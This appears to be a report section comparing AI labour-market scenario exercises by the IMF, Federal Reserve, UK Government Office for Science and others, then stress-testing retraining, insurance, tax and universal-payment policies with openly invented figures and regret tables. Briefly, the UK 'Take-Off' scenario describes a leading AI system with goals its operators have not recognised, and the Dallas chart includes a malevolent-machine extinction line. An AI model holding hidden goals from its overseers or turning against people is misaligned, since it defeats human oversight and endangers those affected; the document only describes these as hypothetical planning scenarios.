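Two exercises come from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, written by Wynne and Derr for its Dallas branch, includes two kinds of singularity in a chart. The other exercise is a series of speeches by Governor Michael Barr, of which *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) has the most detail on jobs. The table also covers *The Four Futures of Work* (2019) by the RSA, a British charity, and work by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG).

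| Exercise | What varies | Most capable machines | Jobs in that case | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2019 | Several factors, combined into four futures for 2035 | Short of a singularity | People still have work to sell | Machines that can do nearly all work |
| Korinek, 2023 | AGI in 5 years, in 20 years or not in sight | All human work | Wages rise, then collapse | Slow adoption |
| CFG, 2025 | Nine yes-or-no questions | AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Not among the nine questions | Employment |
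| Wynne and Derr, 2025 | Income per person up to 2050 | Able to produce everything | Not covered | Wages and ownership |
| Barr, 2025–26 | How fast and how far AI changes the economy | A broad range of office and manual jobs | Many people may have no paid work | Dates and figures |
| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | AI's progress and workers' readiness | Close to AGI | Mass displacement if workers are not ready | Capable machines that spread slowly |
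| Barhoumi and colleagues (IMF), April 2026 | Diffusion only | Most cognitive and physical tasks | Widespread displacement | Machines that fall short |
| Government Office for Science, June 2026 | Six uncertainties | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels | Capable machines that spread slowly |

### Choosing what to vary

A set of scenarios covers only the factors chosen as its axes. Arnold Kling, an American economist, drew an early grid that combined the pace of technology with whether the United States reformed its entitlements, mainly public pensions and health insurance for older people. The two factors are related because a fast-growing economy can afford benefits that a slow-growing one can't. But payroll taxes pay for most of those pensions and part of the health insurance. If machines produced the growth and wages fell, the pension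 fund could run out of money even while the economy boomed, and Kling's grid would not show it.

The RSA's four scenarios for Britain in 2035 feature dominant technology companies, close electronic monitoring of workers, an economic crash, and growing demand for emotional and caring work. The RSA set the singularity aside, and few labour economists would have objected in 2019. But this left planners who relied on the report without a scenario in which machines could do nearly all the work.

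CFG's five futures have the opposite weakness. Job losses are not among their nine main questions, so a ministry could use their descriptions of the technology but would have to work out the effects on the labour market on its own.

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, describes its method in the most detail. It created its first set of scenarios with more than 70 experts in 2023 and published them in 2025. The team chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It then used morphological analysis, as CFG did, to rule out implausible combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative, so the other eight were dropped even though they had passed the plausibility test.

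The 2026 update uses six uncertainties because the office separated labour displacement from adoption. Reviewers prompted the change, which is sensible because widely used AI may still displace few workers. The office kept most of its earlier themes and replaced only one scenario with an entirely new one.

Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. A high score for distribution means many companies and countries have access to the best AI, and a high score for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers.

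| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Each scale runs between outcomes that are plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. The scores are also rough. Slow Burn, for example, has a 3 for distribution in the scenario itself but a 2 in an annex.

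Take-Off is the scenario closest to a singularity. AI automates AI research and begins to improve itself rapidly, and from 2029 the best systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An American partnership between government and companies controls these systems, China is close behind, and the leading system has goals that its operators have not recognised. Large companies can run with very few staff. Only half of the people replaced by machines find new work, many of them at lower pay.

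In Take-Off, robots can handle complex tasks in many industries, but jobs with a large physical or face-to-face part remain comparatively stable. The scenario therefore goes beyond cognitive parity without reaching human parity.

### The same machines, different labour markets

In the British scenarios, more capable AI does not always displace more workers. Open Frontier has weaker machines than Augmented Growth but a higher score for displacement. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy offer the clearest comparison, because both score 3 for capability and the office describes their machines in almost the same words. In both scenarios, the machines match an average person at most cognitive tasks and can automate most of what a remote worker does, including projects that might take an experienced person a month.

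In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. About half of businesses have adopted AI, and most companies use it to produce more rather than to cut large numbers of staff. Unemployment is stable, and workers in the jobs most exposed to AI generally become much more productive, which pushes up real wages. These workers' spending creates demand for builders and hospitality staff.

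In Transformation Economy, most businesses have adopted AI, and a machine costs far less than the worker it replaces. Unemployment reaches recession levels. Experienced experts are still in demand, but hiring of beginners collapses in many sectors, so companies run short of experienced people as the older ones retire.

The two scenarios are useful to a labour ministry because they show that knowing what machines can do is not enough to predict employment. They don't show which other factor matters most, because all five of the other scores differ between them. Transformation Economy has much more concentrated control of AI, much less international cooperation, slightly lower security and slightly higher adoption. The displacement score is also an assumption rather than a result. The office defines that axis by whether AI mainly helps workers or replaces them, so it decided the effect on jobs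 when it set the score.

The office expects secure AI to displace more people, because employers will trust it to work without supervision. Yet Augmented Growth has the more secure AI and the lower displacement. The legal limits and scarce computing power in that scenario must outweigh this greater trust, but the office doesn't say by how much.

Transformation Economy and Take-Off also rest on different assumptions about spending. In Transformation Economy, displaced workers buy less and profits go abroad, which cancels nearly all the growth AI would otherwise bring. In Take-Off, just as many displaced workers remain jobless, but luxury spending by the rich and an investment boom keep the economy growing rapidly. A treasury would need to know which scenario is more likely, since rapid growth would give it more to tax.

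The IMF workshop varied only the speed of diffusion between its two scenarios, which made the comparison cleaner. Barhoumi and colleagues report that both followed the timelines of the heads of leading AI companies, which are much faster than those behind most economic forecasts. In both scenarios, AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, and by the early 2030s machines are technically able to do most cognitive and physical tasks. This is close to human parity, so the scenarios match the slow-diffusion and fast-diffusion cases in the parity half of the employment ministry's matrix.

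In the slow version, which the IMF calls "baseline diffusion", strict licensing, safety rules and job protection limit the use of machines, and many companies struggle to use them. In 2027, investors begin to doubt the returns on data centres. In "runaway diffusion", AI agents help to spread the technology, robots build more robots, and some companies have no employees at all. Employers still pay people in many parts of the economy, but increasingly by choice rather than need.

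About 50 people took part in December 2025, including IMF staff, outside economists and AI experts. They split into six groups, and each discussed one scenario, first without any change in policy and then with governments responding. Participants expected widespread job displacement in both scenarios, including in routine manual work, and expected faster losses under runaway diffusion.

The participants' most useful point for a labour ministry is that when the technology spreads slowly, young and inexperienced workers are more likely to lose out, because licences, unions and political influence protect older workers. Some people also give up looking for work. Participants thought displaced workers might move to countries where machines had not yet taken over the same tasks, giving skilled office workers a new reason to emigrate.

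These opinions come from a one-day discussion in which no group compared the two scenarios directly, so some of the contrast between the scenarios may reflect who was in each group. Participants also expected certain highly skilled workers to gain because their skills complement AI. That is hard to reconcile with machines that can do most cognitive work, unless those workers specialise in the remaining work.

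The British scenarios include no equivalent of the IMF's slow version. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, though it acknowledges that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could prevent this. A ministry that used only the British scenarios would therefore overlook the possibility that machines could do far more than employers use them for.

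The World Economic Forum used workers' skills as an axis instead of diffusion. Its scenarios differ in whether AI advances exponentially or incrementally, and whether skills for working with AI are widespread or limited. In "The Age of Displacement", AI advances quickly and few workers are ready. Technology carries out more than half of all tasks by 2030, up from 22% in 2025, and nearly 90% in the most exposed sectors. Displaced people look for care and casual work, but there are not enough of these jobs for them all.

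In "Supercharged Progress", AI advances equally fast but the workforce is well prepared. New occupations grow quickly, many people direct teams of AI agents, and some countries avoid mass unemployment. Training in this scenario protects employment better than pay. In the full narrative, which is less cheerful than the summary, wages plummet across most sectors, and pay in care and hospitality erodes as more people compete for those jobs.

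If AI advances slowly and workers are well prepared, the Forum expects them to use it as an assistant in a "Co-Pilot Economy". If they are badly prepared, it expects "Stalled Progress", in which companies automate routine jobs to make up for a shortage of skilled staff. Skilled trades and manual occupations become more valuable.

Readiness is a useful axis as long as machines need people to direct them. Training someone to supervise twenty AI agents is valuable if the agents make mistakes that she can catch, but it is worth little if they stop making such mistakes. The Forum's scenarios never reach that point, because AGI is still a looming prospect in 2030 even when AI advances exponentially. A ministry that relies on them could therefore be too confident that training would help workers if machines matched human capabilities.

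### How likely are the extreme scenarios?

Most of these exercises include no probabilities. The British office says that estimating them was outside its scope, and the IMF chose its fast timeline to prepare for events outside the usual range of forecasts. In December 2023, however, Korinek put the chance of each of his three scenarios above 10%, while stressing that he was very uncertain.

The three scenarios are business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five years (by the end of 2028). His figures are enough to show that a government should not ignore any of them, but they are so loose that either business as usual or AGI within five years could have a probability of almost 80%.

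Korinek linked the scenarios to a disagreement about whether the brain limits how complex a task people can do. If it doesn't, workers can keep moving to harder tasks as machines take over the easier ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If it does, machines will eventually reach that limit and workers will have no harder tasks to move to. He pointed out that biology limits the brain's computing capacity and that people exchange information slowly through speech and the senses.

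This argument is about thinking, and Korinek first defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task. But in his scenarios he assumes that AGI can perform all human work. That is a much stronger assumption, because it includes jobs that require manual skill, such as plumbing and nursing. A limit on what brains can do is not evidence of when robots will have capable hands.

He calls AGI within 20 years his "baseline", and the IMF uses the same word for a future in which machines can do most work. Officials normally use "baseline" for what will happen if nothing unusual occurs, so a reader who skims the headings could easily conclude that the IMF expects machines to match human capabilities by the early 2030s.

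Wynne and Derr's chart from June 2025 shows American income per person since 1870 and several possible paths to 2050. In the "benign" singularity, machines improve ever faster until they can produce everything and scarcity ends, so income shoots up. In the other singularity, machines become malevolent and people go extinct, so income falls to zero. Wynne and Derr considered these extreme outcomes improbable.

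They put little weight on either line, mainly because they saw little empirical evidence for such outcomes and because, like Jones, they noted that income per person had long grown steadily, by their estimate at about 1.9% a year. They thought it more reasonable to suppose that AI would add 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade.

That figure is at the bottom of a range from economists at the bank Goldman Sachs, who estimated a boost of 0.3 to 3 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. Wynne and Derr don't explain why they chose the lowest estimate. If income per person would otherwise grow by 1.9% a year, an extra 0.3 points for ten years would make it about 3% higher in 2050. The median estimate would make it 16% higher, and the top one 34%.

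In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Sean Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, complained that neither of the chart's singularity lines came from a model and called them "stories with axes". He thought that a central bank should curb such myths instead of spreading them, and that the chart's real lesson was the steady historical trend.

Richey is right that the lines have no model behind them, and drawing them next to 150 years of data makes them look more authoritative than they are. But Wynne and Derr described both lines as hypothetical and told readers not to put much weight on them. Richey's evidence is that output, employment and incomes had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. That is a good argument that an economic singularity has not begun, but it is little help in predicting what would happen if machines could do every job.

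A more serious fault for labour-market planning is that the chart shows only average income per person. The benign line would look the same whether everybody became rich or wages collapsed and the owners of machines received all the income. Planners also can't tell from the chart whether people would still have jobs.

Barr has paid more attention to employment, and his scenarios have changed over time. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Barr (2025) described two futures that February, one of gradual change and one of profound transformation. In May he applied them to the labour market. In the gradual future, AI takes over some tasks in many occupations. There might be fewer programmers, lawyers and drivers, but jobs remain plentiful and higher productivity raises wages.

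In Barr's transformative scenario, AI and robots take over a broad range of jobs. He expected plumbers and mechanics to keep their jobs for some time because machines lack their dexterity, carers because families want a person, and judges because the law requires one. He declined to predict how many jobs would be left. He also imagined medical breakthroughs and more leisure, and thought society would have far greater resources to deal with the disruption.

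He also explained why a central bank should care. The Federal Reserve tries to judge how low unemployment can go before inflation picks up, a level that nobody can observe directly. If AI left many people with the wrong skills, that level could rise. The bank might then mistake lasting unemployment for an ordinary slump and cut interest rates, which would raise inflation rather than employment.

In February 2026 Barr returned to the subject in a New York speech, *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (2026), which set out three scenarios. They ranged from AI adoption that wrecks the job market to a complete stall in uptake, according to Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026). He now called the most disruptive one a "jobless boom" (Gioino, 2026). Lichtenberg (2026) quoted him as saying that it could leave many people "essentially unemployable", although the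 data so far pointed to gradual change. Within a year, Barr had added a scenario in which AI disappoints and described the transformative one in harsher terms.

### Most scenarios stop at office work

Among the exercises that describe employment in any detail, only Korinek's and the IMF's assume machines that can do manual work in general. The two are not independent, because Korinek also co-organised the workshop behind the IMF's scenarios. He advised the British office too, and Barr quoted him in May 2025. The Windfall Trust, which helped design the IMF's scenarios, was also represented among the British office's outside advisers. When these exercises agree, this is partly because some of the same people contributed to them.

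Stopping at office work is reasonable because robots are further behind than software, but it means most of the scenarios leave other jobs for displaced workers to move into. In Transformation Economy, the British office expects people to move into care, hospitality and construction during the 2030s, at much lower wages. The World Economic Forum expects a similar move but doubts there will be enough jobs for everyone. If machines become as capable as the IMF assumes, those jobs could disappear too.

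Take-Off scores 5 for both capability and displacement, the highest scores that the office considers plausible by 2030. It does not test the worst case, because a singularity scenario in which robots could also do building and care work would be much harder on workers.

The British Department of Health and Social Care chose three such scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It treated highly capable AI as a certainty and asked how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies to check whether the results were credible, and examined the effects on staff and patients.

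The department left out the two scenarios with slower progress, so it did not test what would happen if it relied on AI that never arrived. It listed access, security, adoption and cooperation as its remaining uncertainties, but not labour displacement, although it studied the workforce separately. Much of that workforce washes, lifts and treats people by hand. The original scenarios cover this kind of work least, so the extension beyond 2030 matters more for a health ministry than for most other ministries.

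The Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry with the most direct interest in job displacement, seems to have been absent from the workshops. It runs Britain's jobcentres and pays its unemployment benefits, but it is not among the 13 government bodies that the Government Office for Science names as contributors. Those bodies include the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence.

### Words instead of numbers

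None of the British, IMF or Federal Reserve scenarios includes an unemployment rate. The World Economic Forum starts from a global rate of 5% but uses arrows to show how that rate changes in each scenario, and warns that the arrows are only illustrative. Korinek charts output and wages from his model, in which everyone who wants a job has one.

Vague scenario descriptions can cover very different outcomes. The British office says that unemployment reaches "recession-era levels" in its Transformation Economy scenario. In Britain the rate peaked at about 8.5% after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 12% in 1984. The office assumes that half of displaced workers find new jobs. If the rest keep looking and unemployment starts at 5%, AI would have to displace about 7% of the workforce to reach the lower peak and about 14% to reach the higher one. The higher peak would leave twice as many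 extra people needing support.

Even 14% is mild compared with the employment ministry's invented figure for parity with fast diffusion, which left 43% of workers without a job.

The exercises differ widely on how fast economies would grow in an AI boom. The British office compares growth in Take-Off with the post-war boom, when Britain's economy grew by about 3% a year. In the World Economic Forum's Supercharged Progress scenario, the world economy grows at nearly 10%. Growth reaches 18% in Korinek and Suh's simulation of AGI in 20 years, and the benign line on the Dallas chart is close to vertical. A briefing could describe all of these futures as "rapid growth", although an economy takes 23 years to double at 3% a year and about four at 18%.

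Planners have reason to avoid numbers because readers tend to remember a figure and forget the assumptions behind it. They can reduce that risk by giving a range, or by showing the calculation so that others can change the inputs. Korinek and Suh showed their calculation, so anyone who thinks they assume too fast a pace of automation can enter a slower one and see how wages change.

### Shorter horizons

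These exercises have come to cover much shorter periods. The RSA looked 16 years ahead in 2019, while the three exercises from 2026 look four or five years ahead. The Dallas chart, which runs to 2050, is an exception. The periods have shortened partly because some organisations kept the same end year as it drew closer. The World Economic Forum chose 2030 for its *Eight Futures of Work* in 2018 and used the same year again in 2026, and the British office used 2030 for both of its sets of scenarios.

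Planners' expectations for 2030 have also changed. The British office's first set of scenarios included one called "AI Disappoints". The office replaced it with "Slow Burn" because it no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slows. In Slow Burn, the most cautious of the new scenarios, AI writes nearly all code by 2030.

Even the updated scenarios may have AI progressing too slowly in places. In the office's middle path, AI completes projects that take an experienced person a month by about 2030. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its latest pace, it would reach a working month in mid-2027. That measure mostly covers software work, so the middle path as a whole may not arrive three years early. Before using the scenarios, a ministry should still check their assumptions about technology against current results.

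A short horizon keeps the technology recognisable and makes the scenarios more credible to busy officials. It suits decisions about short courses or next year's benefits budget, but is much less suitable for planning pensions or training people for occupations they may stay in for 40 years.

The British office adds a few paragraphs on 2040 to each scenario. In both Transformation Economy and Take-Off, it expects large-scale automation of physical work to look increasingly likely by then. The exercise therefore covers human parity, the case that would test a labour ministry most severely, in its least detailed part. The main scenarios end before a student who started a five-year medical degree in autumn 2026 will graduate.

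## How are labour-market policies tested against a singularity scenario, and does the exercise improve decisions?

In a stress test, analysts run one fixed policy through every scenario to find the point where it stops working. Most of the help governments now give displaced workers depends on there being other jobs to move to, so it fails in scenarios where machines can do those jobs too. Experiments suggest that working through scenarios changes what experts recommend, but nobody has shown that the new recommendations turn out better.

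### Running policies through the matrix

All the figures for the employment ministry's imaginary country are invented. The country has 10 million workers and four possible futures for 2035, and it can retrain 150,000 adults a year. Its unemployment insurance pays 60% of a person's last wage for up to a year. When a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, its wage insurance pays half the difference. The government spends $170 billion a year and is considering a universal payment of $15,000 to each of the 10 million, whether they work or not.

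| | Short of parity, slow diffusion | Short of parity, fast diffusion | Parity, slow diffusion | Parity, fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People displaced each year | 33,000 | 200,000 | 190,000 | 1.14 million |
| Retraining | Places for everyone | Places for three in four | Places for four in five, but the new jobs may not last | Places for one in eight, and too few jobs |
| Unemployment insurance | Covers most job searches | Covers most job searches | Misses school-leavers who never find a first job | Runs out for 3.4 million people |
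| Wage insurance | Few people need it | Helps most people who are displaced | Helps most people who are displaced | Misses three in four |
| Revenue from the wage tax at today's 35% | $152 billion | $151 billion | $143 billion | $60 billion |
| Wage tax needed to add the universal payment | 66% | 64% | 69% | Over 100% |

### Retraining and insurance

Retraining can fail long before parity if people lose their jobs faster than colleges can teach them. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, compares two transitions in which machines eventually take over the same amount of work. One takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of that total, and the other takes 4.4 years. In both, the number of people who complete retraining each year is

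*Z*(1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

where *U* is the number of displaced people still trying to change jobs, *Z* is the system's capacity and *ρ* is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. When few people are waiting, twice as many displaced workers means nearly twice as many completions. When the queue is long, completions stay close to *Z* however many people join, and some of those waiting give up.

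In the slower transition, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, a figure Levy Yeyati took from data on past displacement, compared with 26% in the faster one. Each extra displaced worker also makes the others wait longer, which at the peak costs them the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings. By his calculation, the faster transition is worthwhile only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%.

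His model assumes that machines do not take over the jobs that retrained workers move into, so the 26% figure applies when machines spread quickly but fall short of parity with humans. More teachers and training places would help in that scenario. They would do little if machines spread quickly and reached parity, because graduates would have no jobs to take. Barhoumi and colleagues report that participants in the IMF workshop similarly thought reskilling less reliable when the occupations people train for are shrinking.

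The American record of moving jobseekers into new fields is discouraging even without AI. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined about 23 million spells in the main federal programme for jobseekers between 2017 and 2023. Where the records were good enough to tell, 45% of participants returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation. The real results were probably worse, because the data omit many people who dropped out or stayed unemployed. But only about 5% of participants received any training, and most of the rest got job-search help, so the figures are better evidence against job-search help than against training as a way to move people into new fields. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes had the best results.

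Unemployment insurance fails in a different way, because benefits run out after a year. Under parity with fast diffusion, about 860,000 more people end up without work each year from 2031 to 2035, and some 3.4 million of them have used up their benefits by the end of 2035. The fund's spending levels off after the first year, so an official who watched only its accounts might think the crisis had stabilised. School-leavers who have never had a job receive no benefits.

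Barhoumi and colleagues therefore favour payments that can expand quickly and do not depend on having had a job. Governments can move fast when the administrative systems already exist. Britain's furlough scheme opened a month after ministers announced it in March 2020, and at its peak it covered 8.9 million jobs. But it paid people through their employers' payrolls while employers kept the jobs open, so a government could not use the same route for people who had permanently lost their jobs.

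Wage insurance suits fast diffusion short of parity, because most displaced people find work but some have to take lower pay. Someone who goes from $60,000 to $40,000 would get $10,000 a year, half the loss. Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that the wage insurance in an American programme for workers hurt by trade may have raised employment and long-run earnings. Under parity with fast diffusion, the ministry's scheme would look cheap, mainly because 4.3 million people would have no new wage to top up. If the other 1.4 million, who found new jobs, each lost $10,000 in pay, the scheme would cost $7 billion a year.

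### Taxes and universal payments

The ministry's wage tax holds up in three futures and collapses in the fourth. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show why a higher rate would not rescue it. They calculate the most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of output, as

*s* / (1 + *εs*)

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. With *ε* at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income. It falls to 26% when they receive 30%, and to 5% when they receive 5%. Collecting even that 5% would mean taking almost 98% of every wage.

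These figures are shares, so if output had grown tenfold by the time the labour share reached 5%, the maximum would be slightly higher in money terms than at the start. The danger is greatest if the labour share falls before growth accelerates.

Public finances could suffer even in a mild scenario. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily than profits. In its scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in private companies and 2.5% in public services, and output rises by 12%. If public services grow in line with demand, the deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added, because income has moved from wages to capital. If governments hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points, but that saving can disappear if foreigners own the new machines.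 The model has no unemployment, so any extra benefit payments would add to the deficit.

Economists disagree about what should replace the wage tax. Korinek and Lockwood prefer a tax on consumption for as long as people are the main consumers. It reaches the owners of machines when they spend their profits, without discouraging them from building more machines. They calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5% to replace all its present taxes. They would reserve taxes on computing power and robots for a later stage, in which autonomous AI systems use much of what they produce and human spending is too small a part of the economy to tax.

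Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put more weight on taxing capital. They expect income from machines to go mainly to whoever owns scarce hardware, such as chips and robots. A tax on the use of AI software could raise money early on, but in their model software's share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. Companies can also move capital abroad, which is a serious problem for a country acting alone.

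Growiec's team and Korinek and Lockwood agree more about ownership. A public fund that held shares in AI companies would pay little if AI disappointed and a great deal if it displaced most workers, so it would provide the most money when it was most needed. It could also own foreign companies whose profits the government can't tax. But the government would have to buy the shares first, perhaps at boom prices.

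The tax needed to fund the universal payment differs widely between scenarios. If machines fell short of parity and spread slowly, the ministry would have to raise the wage tax from 35% to 66%, while nearly everybody still had a job. If machines reached parity and spread quickly, no wage tax could fund the payment, but raising the profit tax from 15% to 33% would. If half the profits went to foreign owners whom the government could not tax, the profit tax would have to be 65%.

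Growiec and colleagues point out that paying everyone the same amount doesn't narrow the gaps between their incomes, so the effect on inequality depends on who funds the payment. Even so, $15,000 would make a difference to someone with no other income. The payment also has to grow with the economy, because a fixed sum would shrink as a share of average income even as it became easier to fund.

The result of a stress test also depends on what counts as failure. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that each company keeps the savings from replacing its workers, while the loss of those workers' spending falls on all companies. Companies therefore automate more than is good even for their combined profits. Under the paper's test, a universal payment and a tax on capital income both fail because neither changes how many jobs a company automates. Retraining helps partly, and only a tax on automation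 itself fully corrects the problem. Barhoumi and colleagues, however, warn against blunt robot taxes. Two ministries could run the same test and choose different policies if one wants to support people who lose their jobs and the other wants to reduce job losses.

The results can also depend heavily on a single assumption. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the assumption with the least evidence behind it is how much displacement shows up as unemployment. Changing it within a plausible range moves the unemployment rate by more than 20 percentage points. If a ministry published a single figure from such a model, that figure would mostly reflect this assumption.

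### A regret table

No policy does best in every future, so the ministry has to compare how far each policy falls short of the best one in each future. This shortfall is called regret. The table compares retraining, income support that expands with need, and a universal payment introduced now. The scores are invented and weigh help for workers against cost. Regrets are in brackets.

| Policy | Short of parity, slow | Short of parity, fast | Parity, slow | Parity, fast | Largest regret |
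|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 4 (0) | 8 (0) | 5 (2) | 1 (9) | 9 |
| Scalable income support | 3 (1) | 6 (2) | 7 (0) | 8 (2) | 2 |
| Universal payment now | −4 (8) | 1 (7) | 5 (2) | 10 (0) | 8 |

Scalable support is the choice under the minimax regret rule because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy. It is the best choice in only one of the four futures but is never far from the best.

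This depends on the support being scalable. If the benefits agency couldn't register millions of claimants in time, the policy might score 2 instead of 8 under parity with fast diffusion. Its largest regret would then be 8, the same as for the universal payment. The ministry would learn more from a drill with a million simulated claims than from refining the other eleven scores.

The rule gives a one-in-a-million future as much influence as a likely one. Its choice can also change when a policy that nobody would choose is added. Suppose a fourth policy scored 16 under fast diffusion short of parity and −10 in every other future. Scalable support would then have a regret of 10 under fast diffusion short of parity, and the rule would switch to retraining, whose largest regret would still be 9.

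### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

The other common method is to multiply each of a policy's scores by the probability of that future and add up the results. If the other three futures are equally likely, scalable support scores higher than retraining once the probability of parity with fast diffusion reaches about 5%. The universal payment scores highest only above 70%. An official who puts the probability at 10% and one who puts it at 60% can therefore agree on scalable support.

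The planners still need some caution, because the 5% threshold depends on how the remaining probability is divided. On their earlier figures, if parity and fast diffusion are independent, there is a 6% chance of both. That is above the threshold, but retraining still wins by 4.92 to 4.58 because slow diffusion without parity has a 56% chance. If parity would make fast diffusion 80% likely, and the overall chances of each stay the same, scalable support wins by 4.38 to 4.12. The choice of policy therefore depends on whether the two axes are related, which may have looked like a technicality when the ministry drew its matrix.

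In July 2026, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with civil society groups, held a workshop on two scenarios for 2030. Like the Government Office for Science, it did not assign them probabilities. Its *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive* explains that scenarios give participants a concrete future to discuss instead of "an abstract debate about probabilities". For example, a union official and an AI engineer who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still agree that it would exhaust an unemployment fund.

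Korinek did attach rough probabilities to his scenarios. He proposes that teams of experts update them regularly, and that governments start small basic incomes they can scale up when necessary. In the example above, even rough probabilities narrow the choice.

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed a way to combine scenario planning with forecasting in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners first write scenarios, then work out which near-term events would make each one more likely, and ask forecasters with good records to estimate the chances of those events. A forecast about next year's hiring can be scored next year, long before a forecast about 2035 can be.

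*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares climate policies across 100 versions of the models that link the economy and the climate. It averages over the uncertain numbers within each version, where probabilities are available, and uses minimax regret across versions, where experts have no agreed probabilities. A labour ministry could likewise average over ordinary recessions within each future and compare regrets between futures.

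It seems best for the ministry to calculate the thresholds first and then ask for probabilities. If all the estimates fall on the same side of a threshold, their exact values don't affect the choice. If people refuse to give any estimate, the choice rests on the minimax rule or on whichever scenario officials found most memorable.

### What scenarios do to people's judgement

A memorable scenario can seem more likely than it is. Every detail added to a story makes it less probable, since one more thing has to come true, but often makes it easier to believe. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock describes a similar mistake among political experts. When they worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, they raised the probability of one outcome after another until the total exceeded 100%. The open-minded experts,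 who were usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this than the dogmatic ones.

The same bias could be useful if people start out too sure that the future will resemble the present. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments in which business students gave ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Schoemaker concluded that scenarios exploit the conjunction fallacy to counteract overconfidence. These experiments had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges simply because they thought about the question for longer.

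An experiment with a control group gave the opposite result. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population up to five decades ahead. Students who had read scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who hadn't. The undergraduates knew less about the topics they were forecasting than Schoemaker's business students did about theirs, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

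*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of people who make such investment decisions for a living. The researchers held three workshops with American transport agencies that were deciding on investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Managers, planners and company owners first recommended for or against each investment and rated their confidence. Each then spent the morning in a group that worked through a single scenario. In the afternoon all the groups compared results, and everyone answered the same questions again.

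At a state transport department, experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in it in 189 of 343 judgements (55%). At a port, they did so in 198 of 285 (69%). Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814, but some experts became surer and others less sure, depending on how well an investment had done in the scenarios. After seeing several scenarios, experts also preferred more flexible investments.

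These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and a day of talking to other experts might have changed some minds even without the scenarios. The 55% and 69% are therefore upper limits on the scenarios' effect.

Experts who had worked through one scenario became more favourable to whatever did well in it. The IMF workshop groups' views on basic income or reskilling may therefore partly reflect which scenario each group was given. A ministry can reduce this effect by having its officials work through all four scenarios before asking what they recommend.

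The preference for flexibility fits the regret table, where scalable support does best because the government can expand it later. But that preference doesn't show that flexible policies work better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, the Phadnis team's account for managers, calls the evidence of an effect on executives' judgement "almost nonexistent". The evidence on results is no better. One field study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for them.

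### Does it distract from present harms?

Officials who spend their time planning for a world without work may neglect people who are losing jobs now. The Partnership on AI reports that American employers blamed AI for more than 100,000 layoffs in the first half of 2026, nearly double the figure for all of 2025. Some employers may be using AI as an excuse for layoffs that follow from hiring too many people after the pandemic, but the workers need help either way. In the slower of the partnership's two scenarios, short contracts and unstable incomes spread while the unemployment rate stays too low to cause alarm.

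Korinek replies that the policy problems are real even if full AGI does not arrive soon. A benefits system that could reach millions of people quickly would also help the 200,000 people a year who would lose their jobs if AI spread quickly without matching human capabilities. The Partnership on AI is looking for "no-regrets" actions like this, which would be worth taking in any future.

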